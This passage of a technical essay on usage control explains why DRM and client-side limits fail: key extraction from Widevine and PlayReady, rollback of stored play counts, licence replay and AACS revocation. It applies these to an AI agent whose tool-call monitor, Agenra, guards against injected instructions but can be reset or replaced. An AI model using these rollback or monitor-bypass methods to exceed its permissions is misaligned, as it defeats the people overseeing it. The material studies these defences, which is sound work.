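When no component can force the recipient to fulfil a duty, Pretschner and colleagues propose replacing it with a related duty that the provider can at least observe. In work on legal compliance, Breaux, Antón and colleagues (2005) had similarly distinguished policies that software enforces from policies for which named staff are accountable.

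Some duties are hard even to monitor. *On Obligations*, by Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, gives the example of a promise not to redistribute data, since the provider may be unable to see what the recipient sends to others. The firm's agent could send a second report to an insurer without leaving any trace at the hospital.

The hospital can enforce a limit on how many times the agent fetches the record, because each request goes to the hospital's own server. It can observe whether a report arrives on time. It could also require the firm to send a signed statement of deletion within a week of finishing the audit. The hospital would know whether the statement had arrived, and a false statement would give it stronger grounds for a claim. But it would still have to find the surviving copy to prove the statement was false.

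## Why a program on the recipient's machine cannot reliably hide its key

Usage control models assume a monitor that the recipient cannot alter. A DRM player also has to keep its key secret from the person who owns the machine. The argument that software cannot do this reliably has three steps:

1. A player has to decrypt a film before it can show it. At some moment, the machine therefore holds the decrypted film and either the key or something that does the key's work.
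2. The owner controls the machine. She can read its memory, pause the player in a debugger and replace parts of the operating system, including those the player uses to check for a debugger.
3. Everything she needs to unlock the film is therefore within her reach. The maker of the player can only make it hard to find and recognise.

A stronger cipher does not change any of these steps, because the recipient is still the attacker, as in Doctorow's example of Alice and Bob. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, had made the same point in late 2002 in *More on Unbreakable DRM*, a post on his blog, Freedom to Tinker. Unbreakable ciphers exist, and Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that the one-time pad is one of them. Felten compared encryption to an armoured truck carrying a shop's takings to the bank. Robbers cannot reach the money on the road, but someone has to open the truck at the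 bank, and DRM is like having a criminal run the bank.

Bruce Schneier argued in *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* (2000) that a skilled user can find a program's security code and switch it off. He gave the example of the online game Quake, whose users ran programs called bots to react faster than a human could. The designers kept trying to disable the bots, and users defeated every measure. He thought secure hardware might delay professionals by a few years, but that someone would break any software player within weeks. He also cited a Stephen King e-book that appeared in unprotected copies two days after its release.

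Schneier saw some use for such software. For example, an email program that makes old messages unreadable can help a company whose honest employees forget to delete them. But he wrote that there is "no possible way" to achieve the protection DRM sellers promised when the attacker is skilled. Felten was more cautious and called DRM fundamentally insecure "at least based on today's state of the art". Schneier's examples support Felten's claim better than his own, because a list of broken products doesn't show that a secure one is impossible.

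### What a program can hide from its owner

A program can hide some secrets from its owner. For example, a program that checks a password can store only a hash of it, the output of a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. When someone types a password, the program hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. The owner cannot discover a long, random password even by reading every instruction, but she can change the program to skip the comparison.

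A player's key is harder to hide because the player must use it to decrypt a film. DRM makers try to hide the key with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same job but is difficult to understand. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010, first published in 2001), Barak, Goldreich and colleagues investigated whether a general method could securely obfuscate every program.

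Their standard was the "virtual black box". Someone who has the obfuscated code should learn nothing from it that she could not learn by running the program and looking at the results. More formally, an obfuscator O turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function. For every efficient attacker A, there must be an efficient simulator S that can run P but cannot see its code, such that:

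`| Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P = 1] | is negligible`

The first term is the probability that the attacker answers "yes" to some question after studying the code, and the second is the probability that the simulator answers "yes" after only running the program. If the two are almost equal, studying the code gives the attacker no useful advantage over running the program.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can meet this standard for every program. A simplified version of their counterexample is a program that contains three long random secrets, a, b and c, and follows these rules:

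- If the input is a, output b.
- If the input is itself a program that outputs b when given a, output c.
- Otherwise, output nothing.

Suppose a program contains three secret values, a, b and c. It outputs b when given a, and it outputs c when given any program that turns a into b. Someone who can only run this program has practically no chance of seeing c, because they would have to guess a, or write a program that turns a into b without knowing either value. Someone who has the code can give the program a copy of itself as input. The copy turns a into b, so the program outputs c. Scrambling the code does not prevent this, because the scrambled program must still follow the same rules.

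Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived", and a film player does not behave like it. They also constructed encryption schemes that meet the standard definitions of security, but whose key anyone can compute from any program that encrypts with it. A DRM maker therefore cannot assume that a general tool will hide the key of every secure cipher. But these schemes are also artificial, and the theorem does not settle whether a program could hide a key for AES, the standard cipher that streaming services use for films.

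Goldwasser and Kalai note in *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* that other researchers had found ways to obfuscate point functions, which, like the password check, respond to only one input. They argue, however, that contrived programs are unlikely to be the only ones that cannot be obfuscated when the attacker may have some additional information.

Even a perfect black box would protect only the key, because a player must output the decrypted film. An owner who cannot find the key can still run the player and save that output.

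### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same output for the same input, nobody should be able to tell efficiently which of them an obfuscated program came from. Researchers published the first candidate for a general method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai presented a method whose security rests on well-studied assumptions about hard mathematical problems.

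This guarantee is of limited use to the maker of a player. Suppose one version of the player contains the key in plain view, and another does the same job without exposing it. Obfuscating the first version would hide the key, because nobody could distinguish the result from an obfuscated copy of the second. But a maker who had the second version could ship it directly, and if no such version exists, the guarantee does not protect the key.

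Cryptographers have overcome this difficulty for some purposes by redesigning the encryption together with the program. They have used this approach to derive functional encryption, which could let an analytics firm compute infection rates without reading patients' records. Other designs also use obfuscation. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), a trusted party publishes obfuscated programs that let people create quantum signing keys that each work only once.

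These results count against Schneier's "no possible way" as a claim about keys. If the underlying assumptions hold, some programs can use a secret without revealing it to their owners. However, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* that the constructions with well-founded assumptions are insecure against quantum computers. The main alternatives use problems on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) report in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete* that all of these candidates need new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken.

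This kind of obfuscation also requires far too many computing resources for a film player. One early implementation turned a circuit of 16 logic gates into 31 gigabytes of data. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) proposes a more efficient method but still describes the field as "far from practical". PSE's *Machina iO*, the roadmap of a project to make such obfuscation usable, puts overall progress at 10 per cent and lists "≥64-bit obfuscation" among its aims for 2026. AES, by comparison, processes data in 128-bit blocks.

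### White-box cryptography

Commercial players use white-box cryptography, which is faster but has weaker foundations. It merges the key with the cipher's tables so that the key never appears in memory as a separate number. The name refers to an attacker who can see inside the program while it runs.

AES repeatedly combines each byte of data with a byte derived from the key and replaces the result according to a public substitution table. In simplified form, one such step is:

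`T(x) = S(x ⊕ k)`

Here x is the data byte, k is the secret key byte, ⊕ combines them bit by bit, and S is the public table. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the maker can calculate T for all of them in advance. The player then contains the table T and does not need k.

This alone hides very little. S is public and reversible, so anyone who looks up T(0) finds S(k) and can work back to k. The maker therefore scrambles the values that pass between tables:

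`T′(x) = g(S(f⁻¹(x) ⊕ k))`

f⁻¹ undoes the scrambling from the previous table, and g applies a new scrambling that the next table undoes. The final output is the same as in ordinary AES, but the owner sees only scrambled values along the way.

The protection lasts only until someone works out how to undo the scrambling. Researchers published a white-box version of AES in 2002, and by 2004 others had shown how to recover its key. Even if nobody can recover the key, a thief can copy all the tables and decrypt with them. DRM makers therefore keep their designs secret and surround the tables with obfuscated code. Secrecy slows an attack, but it also keeps independent cryptographers from checking the design before millions of people use it.

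### DVDs and the unprotected player key

The Content Scramble System (CSS), which protected films on DVD, failed in 1999 for simpler reasons. Its keys were only 40 bits long, so there were about 1.1 trillion possible keys. A computer testing ten million keys per second could try them all in about 30 hours, and flaws in the cipher shortened the search further.

CSS also depended on every manufacturer keeping its keys secret. Each licensed manufacturer had its own player keys, and each disc carried the disc's key encrypted under all of them, so any single player key could open almost any disc. Programmers found one in a software player from the company Xing, which had failed to disguise it. They could then use weaknesses in the cipher to work out other manufacturers' keys.

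The short keys are poor evidence for Schneier's general claim, because the designers could have avoided them. The exposed player key is better evidence, because a longer key would have been just as easy to read in Xing's program, and any other manufacturer could have made the same mistake.

### Widevine's software version

Later systems used long keys and standard ciphers, so their failures are a better test of whether software can hide a key. Widevine, which Google acquired in 2010, protects video for Netflix, Disney+ and many others. *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) cites an estimate that more than five billion devices use it. Phones with suitable hardware can run its sensitive parts in a protected area. Other devices use a software-only version called L3, which normally receives video below high definition.

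On Android, Widevine uses a chain of keys. A root key on the device protects the delivery of a private key, the private key decrypts a temporary session key, and the session key gives access to the key for a film. Someone who obtains the root key can therefore work down the chain to the key for any film that the software version of Widevine is allowed to receive.

In January 2019, the security researcher David Buchanan announced on Twitter that he had broken L3. He said its white-box version of AES was vulnerable to differential fault analysis, in which an attacker causes errors in a calculation and compares the faulty results with correct ones. The owner of a computer is well placed to do this because she can interfere with any program running on it. *Looney Tunes* (2021), a study of music streaming services, mentions a similar claim by the company Fidus Information Security, which said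 it had decrypted an episode of *Stranger Things*. Neither Buchanan nor Fidus published a working demonstration, so outsiders could not verify their claims at the time.

Stronger evidence came in late 2020, when Tomer Hadad released code containing a private key he had extracted from Widevine in the Chrome browser. Google had the code removed from GitHub and patched the software. The key was for RSA, a public-key cipher, whereas Buchanan had described an attack on AES. Patat and colleagues also found that Widevine in browsers relies on a white-box version of an RSA key. White-box protection had therefore failed in a widely used product, even though its designers had kept the details secret.

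Patat and colleagues recovered a root key from the software version of Android's DRM without undoing its obfuscation. They first studied the hardware-protected version, whose code Google had left unobfuscated and with many readable debugging messages, to learn how the protocol worked and when the software version would have to load its root key. They then found the key unencrypted in the memory of a Nexus 5, an old phone, when the software loaded it. Google gave their report its highest priority and issued a patch.

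This closely matches the first step of the argument against trusted clients. The obfuscation hid the instructions that used the key, but the key still had to be in memory at a predictable time. A patch can fix this in one version, but phones that no longer receive updates remain exposed. Patat and colleagues add that all software versions receive the same key for a given film, so the film is only as well protected as the weakest version still in use.

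*Revisiting Widevine L3* (Custodio Romero, October 2025) presented a way to break the root of trust in a legacy version with the kind of fault analysis that Buchanan had mentioned. This supports Buchanan's claim but does not show that the current version has the same flaw. Custodio Romero also notes that services often use L3 only for low-definition video, for which they consider software protection sufficient.

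Some failures did not involve Widevine's keys. Patat and colleagues discovered that Netflix encrypted its video but not its audio tracks. For about twelve hours, anyone with a track's web address could download it, even without a Netflix account. Netflix had not known this, and six other services the group examined did encrypt their audio. Recon's *Adventures in Reversing Streaming DRM Systems* (2025), the announcement of a conference talk, also emphasises years of operational security failures behind intimidating obfuscation. An attacker may not need a key to exceed a licence. In *Narrowbeer*, Roudot and Sabt (2025) replayed the same Widevine licence on different desktop devices.

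### PlayReady on Windows

Microsoft's PlayReady had more layers of software protection. In 2024, Adam Gowdiak of the Polish research lab Security Explorations announced that he had extracted film keys from its software version on Windows 10 and 11. According to the lab's *Microsoft Warbird and PMP*, he used the keys to decrypt high-definition films from the streaming service Canal+ Online. The table lists the protections and why he says they failed.

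| Protection | Intended effect | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated code | Make the program too difficult to analyse | He could reach the keys without understanding most of the code |
| Masked keys | Keep film keys unreadable in memory | For a short time, the only mask was a fixed value that all Windows 10 versions tested had in common; Windows 11 had another |
| White-box tables | Conceal the key during playback | Specially chosen inputs exposed patterns that led to the key |
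| Protected process, backed by the operating system's kernel | Keep other programs away from the player | The attack worked without any additional privileges |

The white-box flaw is probably harder to repair than the fixed mask. Microsoft could change the mask or shorten the time the player relies on it, but the white-box tables have to remain in memory while the film plays. Security Explorations believes that a repair might require an entirely new design.

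Gowdiak also extracted the private keys that a player uses to identify itself to a licence server. Another program can use them to pose as a genuine Windows player, request licences and decrypt the film keys they contain. The licence may still restrict what the customer can do, but the substitute program can ignore those restrictions.

Most of these findings come from one researcher with a commercial interest in the work, so independent checks matter. Gowdiak offered a test based on the licences. One encrypted block in a PlayReady licence contains both the film key and the key used to calculate the signature at the end of the licence. He extracted the signature key, recalculated the signature and got the value that the server had sent. A wrong key would have given a different value, so the match indicates that he had decrypted the block that also holds the film key. He reports successful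 tests for Canal+ Online, Netflix, HBO Max, Amazon Prime Video and Sky Showtime.

SecurityWeek's *Microsoft DRM Hack Could Allow Movie Downloads From Popular Streaming Services* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged an issue with "a subset of content" that relied on software protection and said the company was working with partners to address it. Amazon did not confirm that the published key for its service was real, but said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the technique against Prime Video. The other services did not reply to SecurityWeek.

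In April 2024, Microsoft asked Gowdiak to submit the details through its usual reporting process, which might have earned him a reward, but he refused to do so without a commercial agreement. In November he gave Microsoft the complete research for free, and two weeks later he published a technical description without the code. Security Explorations' *Microsoft Warbird and PMP security research* (2024) states that he had seen no fixes by 19 November 2024. For the seven months before he shared his full results, however, Microsoft had to look for the flaws without them.

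Microsoft also lost some of the secrecy that obfuscation depends on. In June 2024, one of its engineers attached more than 260 internal PlayReady files to a public report about a software crash. Security Explorations says it could use them to build an unobfuscated version of the player's library. Microsoft removed the post within twelve hours of being warned, but the attachment stayed online for about two weeks.

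Gowdiak ran his last published test on 14 October 2025, the day Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 10. The fixed mask was unchanged with the final update installed. His last listed test of the mask on Windows 11 was in March 2025. Some newer computers can protect PlayReady's keys in hardware, but every service he tested accepted the software version when the hardware feature was off.

PlayReady held out longer than Schneier's prediction of weeks would suggest. Gowdiak spent nine months on the Windows research, after six months on an earlier PlayReady project in 2022, although somebody else may have broken it sooner and kept quiet. Software protection can thus delay even an expert for months. But one subscriber with the right skills is enough to release an unprotected copy of a film, and a subscription costs 10 to 15 euros a month in Poland, by Security Explorations' figures.

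### Recording the output

An owner can also ignore the key and record the output. She can photograph the screen, as in Pretschner's example, connect a recorder to the loudspeakers or, if the system allows it, capture the picture as the computer displays it. Felten's armoured truck analogy also applies here, since the player has to unseal the film before the customer can watch it. Better obfuscation or white-box cryptography would not prevent this recording, because these methods hide the key but do not protect the output.

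Stefik was reassured that such recordings lose quality. That loss is a reasonable defence for a film, since some people will pay for a sharper picture. But it does not protect a confidential document, because a slightly blurred photograph of a diagnosis reveals as much as the original file.

Watermarks can sometimes identify who made a recording, but only if the provider obtains a copy. Security Explorations adds that several subscribers can combine their copies to remove or confuse a watermark. Felten reported that a speaker at a 2002 workshop described a simple attack on essentially all the best watermarking methods of the time. Those results are old and concerned film and music, which leave far more room for hidden marks than a short medical note.

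The auditing firm that runs an agent can save an exact, searchable copy of the patient's record without a camera, because its runtime already holds the record as text. Even if the hospital gave the runtime an encrypted record and a perfectly hidden key, the firm could save the text when the runtime passes it to the model.

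## Usage counts and expiry dates stored on the client

A player that hides its key perfectly may still fail to enforce a limit of five plays, because it has to store the number of remaining plays on the owner's laptop. The owner can copy that number before the first play and restore it after the fifth, without finding the key or changing the program.

A count is harder to protect than a key. A key stays the same, so the player only has to prevent the owner from reading it. Reading a count does no damage, but the player has to establish that the number on the disk is the latest one. This is difficult because every earlier number was also correct at some time.

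Security researchers call restoring an earlier state a rollback, and reusing an old message or licence a replay. Sadeghi, Scheibel and colleagues examine both in *Play it once again, Sam*, which deals with "stateful licences", whose contents change with use, like the mutable attributes in UCON. They point out that a rollback needs only an ordinary backup program, or a tool that logs changes to the disk and reverses them. Many computer owners already know how to restore a backup, so a rollback takes less skill than Gowdiak's work on PlayReady's keys, which took months.

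Signing the count does not stop the owner from restoring an old copy that reads "five plays left", because the player did write that copy and its signature is still valid. Encrypting the count does not stop her either, since she can restore a file without being able to read it. Sadeghi and colleagues add that even an encrypted file system cannot protect such a licence, because the owner can replay a complete backup.

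### One report, sent k + 1 times

Suppose the hospital allows the auditing firm's agent to send one report. The runtime stores the number of sends left in a signed file, and the firm does the following:

1. It saves a copy of the file while one send remains.
2. The agent sends the report, and the runtime writes a new signed file with zero sends left.
3. The firm restores the saved copy. The signature is valid and the file shows one send left, so the runtime allows another report.

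The firm can repeat the last step as often as it likes. After k restorations, the agent has sent k + 1 reports. For a permission with n uses, where the owner spends all of them before each restoration, the total is:

`total uses = n × (k + 1)`

Restoring the count three times therefore turns five plays of a song into twenty. If the runtime keeps its log with the count, each restoration also erases the record of the previous report, so the final log shows only one.

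The firm could also copy the saved state to ten servers and send one report from each. Companies copy and restore servers for ordinary reasons, so this can happen by accident. A server that crashes and restarts from last night's backup regains the permissions it used this morning. A second report is therefore weak evidence that the firm meant to cheat.

The designer also has to decide when to subtract a use. If the player subtracts a play after the song ends, the owner can switch off the laptop in the last few seconds and keep the play. If it subtracts the play before the song starts, an honest customer whose laptop crashes can lose a play without hearing the song.

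### Turning back the clock

An expiry date depends on the device's clock, which the owner can usually set. In Stefik's scheme, Larry lends Bob a book for a week, and the clocks in their two machines determine when the loan ends. Bob can extend the loan indefinitely by repeatedly setting his clock back. If Larry sets his clock forward a week, his own copy works again immediately, and both men can read the book at the same time.

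The device could store the latest time it has recorded and reject any earlier time. However, the owner can restore an old copy of that stored time as easily as an old play count, and can roll back both together. The device needs a clock that its owner cannot set, or a trustworthy source of time on the network.

A protected clock can also stop for an honest customer, for example if it loses power where there is no connection to reset it. *Secure clock with grace periods*, a patent for DRM devices, proposes letting playback continue for a limited grace period after such an interruption. An owner can also get this grace period by interrupting the clock on purpose. If each interruption started a new one, she could continue playback indefinitely, so the device would need a protected record of the grace periods already used.

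### Hardware counters, online checks and counts kept by a service

The replay problem in DRM was already familiar when Shapiro and Vingralek published *How to Manage Persistent State in DRM Systems* in 2001. They considered storing the changing data with an outside "locker" service, or giving the device a small amount of secure memory and counters that only go up.

In *Enabling Fairer Digital Rights Management with Trusted Computing*, Sadeghi, Wolf and colleagues describe a system they built for personal computers that detects when licence data have been restored from an old backup. It uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip on the main board with a monotonic counter, which software can increase but not decrease. Whenever the storage program saves licence data, it includes a version number and raises the chip's counter to match. If the owner makes a backup at version 41 and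 then plays a song, both numbers rise to 42. Restoring the backup returns the data to version 41 but leaves the counter at 42, so the program can detect that the data are out of date.

An earlier project tried using an ordinary storage register in an older version of the chip. This did not prevent rollback, because the owner could back up and restore the register too.

The TPM specification that Sadeghi and colleagues used requires the counter to support one increase every five seconds for at least seven years, or about 44 million increases. That is enough for counting song plays but too slow for an agent that makes several calls per second, unless the runtime records the calls in batches. A provider may also need a separate count for every licence. *Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects using a TPM*, by Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, shows how one chip can support a very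 large number of virtual counters on an otherwise untrusted machine.

A counter is also useless if an altered player ignores it, so the chip in Sadeghi and colleagues' system releases the storage key only if the computer started with the approved software. This check does not detect later changes to that software.

The main drawback for customers is unreliability. If a customer completely reinstalls the system, the keys disappear and her licences stop working. The designers count this as a protection against replay, but a customer with a broken disk loses songs she paid for. Stefik's colleagues had raised the same difficulty about backups. A local counter helps protect privacy because it works offline and need not report what the customer plays. Some of that advantage disappears if the provider wants to check the player's software remotely. Sadeghi and colleagues criticise an earlier method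 that revealed everything running on the computer and also allowed replays between two checks.

An online check keeps the count on the provider's server. The player requests permission before each play, and the server subtracts one and sends back the key. Restoring the laptop no longer changes the count. But the customer cannot listen offline, a server failure stops the music, and the provider learns what she plays and when. Checking once a week would reduce these problems, but she could roll back the local count between checks.

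The third remedy is for the service that performs the action to keep the count. If the agent has to deliver its report through the hospital's own mail service, that service can accept one report and refuse the next, whatever the firm has restored. This rules out little offline use, since sending a report requires a connection anyway. It does not stop the firm from sending a report to an insurer through another service, and it cannot limit how often a song plays on the customer's own laptop.

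| Remedy | Offline use | Reliability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware counter | Works offline | Reinstalling the system or replacing the chip can destroy valid licences | Uses can stay private, but remote checks reveal some of the software |
| Online check before each use | Impossible | Every use depends on the connection and the server | The provider learns the time and object of every use |
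| Count kept by the service that acts | Impossible, but the action needs the service anyway | The service has to distinguish a retry after a lost reply from a second request | The service learns about the actions it performs |

### The replayed Widevine licence

An online check works only if the client cannot reuse an old reply. *Formal Analysis of Widevine DRM/EME* (Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues, 2024) describes two protections that Widevine had against this. A random nonce, as in Stefik's exchange between trusted systems, ties each licence to a fresh request. Timestamps and a limited lifetime make the licence expire.

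Roudot and Sabt tested both protections in the software-only version of Widevine for desktop computers. They assumed an attacker who could tamper with Widevine's exchanges with the browser and the operating system, as the owner of such a computer can. Both protections failed because Widevine obtained its random values and the time from the browser and operating system. An attacker could repeat an earlier random value so that an old licence matched a new request, or set the clock back so that Widevine accepted an expired licence.

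A subscriber could therefore create a licence that never expired, and someone without a subscription could reuse it. Roudot and Sabt confirmed this with real streaming services by repeatedly using the same licence on different desktop devices. Nobody had to extract a key, because Widevine itself decrypted the video. Reusing the licence also sent no new request to the licence server, so the server could not refuse it.

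Roudot and Sabt reported the flaw to Widevine, and newer versions fix it. They also published material for reproducing the attack on free content. Others can use it to check how the replay works, but not to check the tests with subscription services.

In *Formal Security Analysis of Widevine through the W3C EME Standard*, Delaune, Lallemand and colleagues (2024) reported a vulnerability that could allow unlimited viewing. They designed a corrected protocol for phones and desktop computers and proved it secure with Tamarin, a tool for analysing protocols. Such proofs usually assume that each random value is new, and on a desktop computer this must remain true even if the owner tries to make values repeat.

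### When a wider permission removes a use

An up-to-date count can still produce the wrong result. If two permissions cover the same action, the monitor has to choose which one to count the use against, and that choice affects what the customer can do later.

Barth and Mitchell (2006), in *Managing Digital Rights using Linear Logic*, found that widening a DRM licence can remove a use it previously allowed. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, work through one of Barth and Mitchell's examples, which follows a standard from the Open Mobile Alliance, an industry group. A customer has one play of song A, B or C, and one play of song D that has an expiry date. She can play A and then D. The seller then widens the dated permission to cover A or D. Under the standard, the player uses dated permissions first, so playing A uses up the dated play. The remaining permission does not cover D,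 so the player will not play it. She could still have heard both songs by starting with D.

With at most two plays, the customer had 11 possible sequences before the change, including playing nothing, and 15 after it. The change added five sequences but removed one of the original 11, a loss that a seller would miss by comparing only the totals.

A different priority rule would not solve the problem. Barth and Mitchell proved that every online algorithm, meaning one that chooses a permission as each action occurs, sometimes refuses under a more flexible licence what it allowed under a narrower one. A small case shows why. Take two permissions for one play each, one covering A or B and the other A or C. The customer plays A first, and the player has to use up one of them without knowing what she wants next:

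- If it uses up "A or B", she can no longer play B. She could have played A and then B if the first permission had covered only B.
- If it uses up "A or C", she can no longer play C. She could have played A and then C if the second permission had covered only C.

Either way, adding A to a permission has taken away a sequence that used to work.

Barth and Mitchell proposed two solutions. A provider can use only a set of "well-behaved" licences for which the problem does not arise, and replace any other licence with an approximation from that set. Alternatively, the player can revise its earlier choices. If the customer plays A and then asks for B, the player can count A against the "A or C" permission instead, which leaves "A or B" for the second song. Their algorithm for this is efficient, although they also proved that deciding whether a licence allows a given sequence is NP-complete, so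 no known method is fast in every case. A player that revises its choices has to store a record of past plays, and that record needs the same protection from rollback as a simple count.

### Changing an agent's permissions

Agenra applies this problem to AI agents. It is a language for writing an agent's permissions, together with a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. Suppose an agent's first permission allows one deletion of file B, and its second allows one deletion of file A. For each call, the monitor uses the first permission in the list that fits and has not run out. A developer then widens the first permission to cover either file.

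| Agent's calls | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete B, then A | Allowed | Allowed |
| Delete A, then B | Allowed | Refused, because deleting A used up the only permission for B |
| Delete A twice | Refused | Allowed, through different permissions |

The change has blocked a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one. A developer who tested only the first order would notice neither error.

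Shivakumar and colleagues keep the first-fit rule and check each change to the permission list before the developer installs it. Their checker tries to show that, after any sequence of allowed calls, the new list allows every call that the old list allows. Some changes always pass, such as raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list. Swapping two neighbouring permissions also passes if no call fits both. For other changes, the system proposes how to match the old counters to the new ones, and the proof assistant Lean verifies the proposal.

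The researchers tested the checker on 51 policy revisions, including all 24 possible orders of a list with four permissions. A separate program explored every allowed sequence and found that 21 revisions preserved all the sequences allowed before the change, while 30 did not. The checker approved exactly those 21. This is a good result on a small set that the researchers wrote themselves and do not present as representative of real changes.

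The checker approved a real change from Dyad, an open-source program for building apps with AI, that raised the free limit from five messages to ten. But Dyad and Agenra count uses differently. Dyad returns a message to the user's allowance if sending fails, while Agenra subtracts the use before the tool runs and never restores it. An agent allowed to send one email can therefore use up its permission without delivering anything if the mail server fails.

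A policy change can preserve every existing task and still be unsafe. In one of Agenra's test applications, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to a designated person once. Raising the limit to two preserves every existing task, so the checker accepts the change, and the agent can send the report a second time if a reviewer approves it. The developer has to check separately that the new policy forbids what it should.

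Agenra protects against an agent that proposes forbidden calls, perhaps because an attacker has hidden instructions in a document the agent reads. The agent cannot change the policy or issue its own approvals. But Shivakumar and colleagues assume that nobody can modify the monitor or the code that passes approved calls to the tools. They enforce the boundary inside a Python process and state that this does not isolate arbitrary Python code. Their proofs that a change preserves old tasks also exclude resets. The auditing firm could use Agenra to stop its own agent from sending a second report, but the hospital could not rely on it to stop the firm, because the firm can replace the monitor or restore it to the state it had before the first report was sent.

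## How one break spreads, and what revocation and law can do

Most people who buy a film will never extract a key or restore an old play count. As Doctorow argued, they only need to find a copy that someone more skilled has unlocked. Four Microsoft engineers had already analysed this weakness of mass-market schemes in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the networks and methods by which people share digital content, from file-sharing programs to copying DVDs for friends. They made three assumptions:

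1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form they can copy.
2. Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

The first assumption holds if a few experts can defeat the protection, or if one copy leaks before anyone protects it. If it does hold, every protection system will leak popular content, and the other two assumptions explain how the leaked copy reaches anyone who wants it. People who download that copy never encounter the DRM, so stronger DRM makes no difference to them.

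Methods of attack can spread in the same way. Biddle and colleagues call a scheme weak against "break once, break everywhere" if what an attacker learns from breaking one player also works on the others. Their standard example was CSS, the system used on DVDs. A scheme that forces attackers to start again with each player is stronger, but one successful break may still be enough for copies of a popular film to spread.

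The damage from a leak depends on how well connected the people sharing it are. If a leaked copy instantly reached everyone interested, even sophisticated DRM would be useless. Even weak DRM would work well if people shared only within isolated circles of friends, as they did with cassettes.

Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to works with thousands or millions of practically anonymous users, and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets, which usually have few recipients. Seltzer, in *Infrastructures of Censorship and Lessons from Copyright Resistance*, similarly points out that the argument assumes mass interest, which an unpopular political text may not attract.

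### A million customers and twenty employees

A simple calculation shows how much the number of recipients matters. Suppose that each of N recipients has the same chance p of leaking a file, independently of the others. The chance that nobody leaks it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so:

`chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^N`

The table uses invented numbers. In the first row, a million customers receive a film, and one in 100,000 is able and willing to leak it. In the second, twenty employees of the auditing firm can read a patient's record, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it.

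| | Recipients (N) | Chance per recipient (p) | Chance of at least one leak | Same, with p halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | above 99.99% | 99.3% |
| Patient's record | 20 | 0.01 | about 18% | about 10% |

Each employee is a thousand times more likely to leak than each customer, yet the record is much safer than the film. Better protection also helps the record more, since halving p nearly halves the record's risk but hardly changes the film's. The film's risk would fall to 18 per cent only if no more than about one customer in five million were able and willing to leak it.

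In practice, the chances of a leak are not independent. All twenty employees may rely on the same agent runtime, so one badly configured server could expose the record however careful they are. If many firms use the same runtime, an attack exploiting a published flaw in it could also spread among them, as the attack on CSS spread among DVD owners.

One leaked copy of a film makes the protection on every other copy pointless. A leaked medical record exposes one patient, and perhaps the firm responsible, but it doesn't expose other patients' records. The harm to that patient is no smaller, though, and it may take only one reader, such as an employer, to cause it.

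### How AACS excludes a compromised player

Later disc systems included revocation, which withdraws a device's or program's ability to obtain or decrypt further content. AACS, the system for Blu-ray discs and their former rival HD DVD, is a good example. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), the specification from the body that licenses the system, describes the procedure:

1. The manufacturer puts a set of secret device keys from AACS LA into each player. A player may have its own set or share one with other players.
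2. Each disc carries a media key block, which contains encrypted copies of a media key. A player needs the media key to decrypt the film and uses its device keys to obtain it.
3. If an attacker extracts a player's device keys, AACS LA can issue a new block for future discs.
4. Valid players can still obtain the media key from the new block, but the compromised device keys no longer work.

It is difficult to exclude one player without changing the keys in millions of others. AACS assigns each set of device keys to a leaf of a tree with room for about two billion sets. A player can compute the key for every leaf except its own. To exclude player C from a group of four, AACS LA encrypts the media key under the key for C's leaf, so players A, B and D can decrypt it but C cannot.

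Excluding both A and C is harder because each can compute the other's key, so the system has additional keys for each smaller group. For the pair A and B, AACS LA uses a key that only B can compute, and for the pair C and D, one that only D can compute. On average, a block needs 1.28 encrypted copies of the media key for each excluded player. Each copy takes 16 bytes, so excluding a thousand players requires only about 20 kilobytes of key data.

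Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007), a series of blog posts by Felten and his colleague Alex Halderman, points out that AACS LA must know which keys have leaked before it can revoke them. An attacker who publishes device keys reveals this. A more careful attacker keeps them secret and runs a website where people submit the encrypted header from a disc and receive the key to that film.

The Princeton CITP series explains how AACS LA could trace the keys behind such a site. AACS LA would submit an invented header that only half of all possible players could open, and whether the site returned a key would show which half its player was in. About 31 such tests would identify one player among two billion, provided the site always returned a key when it could. An operator with keys from several players could make this harder by refusing some headers he could open, or could accept requests only from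 people he knew.

Revocation also cannot change discs that are already on sale. The compromised keys still open every disc they could open before.

### The 2007 revocation and its cost to customers

In the months before April 2007, attackers extracted keys from software players, including Corel's WinDVD. The keys could decrypt every disc sold up to then. Revoking them immediately would have prevented honest customers from playing new discs on these players, so AACS LA arranged for manufacturers to offer online updates with new keys before discs that excluded the old keys reached the shops.

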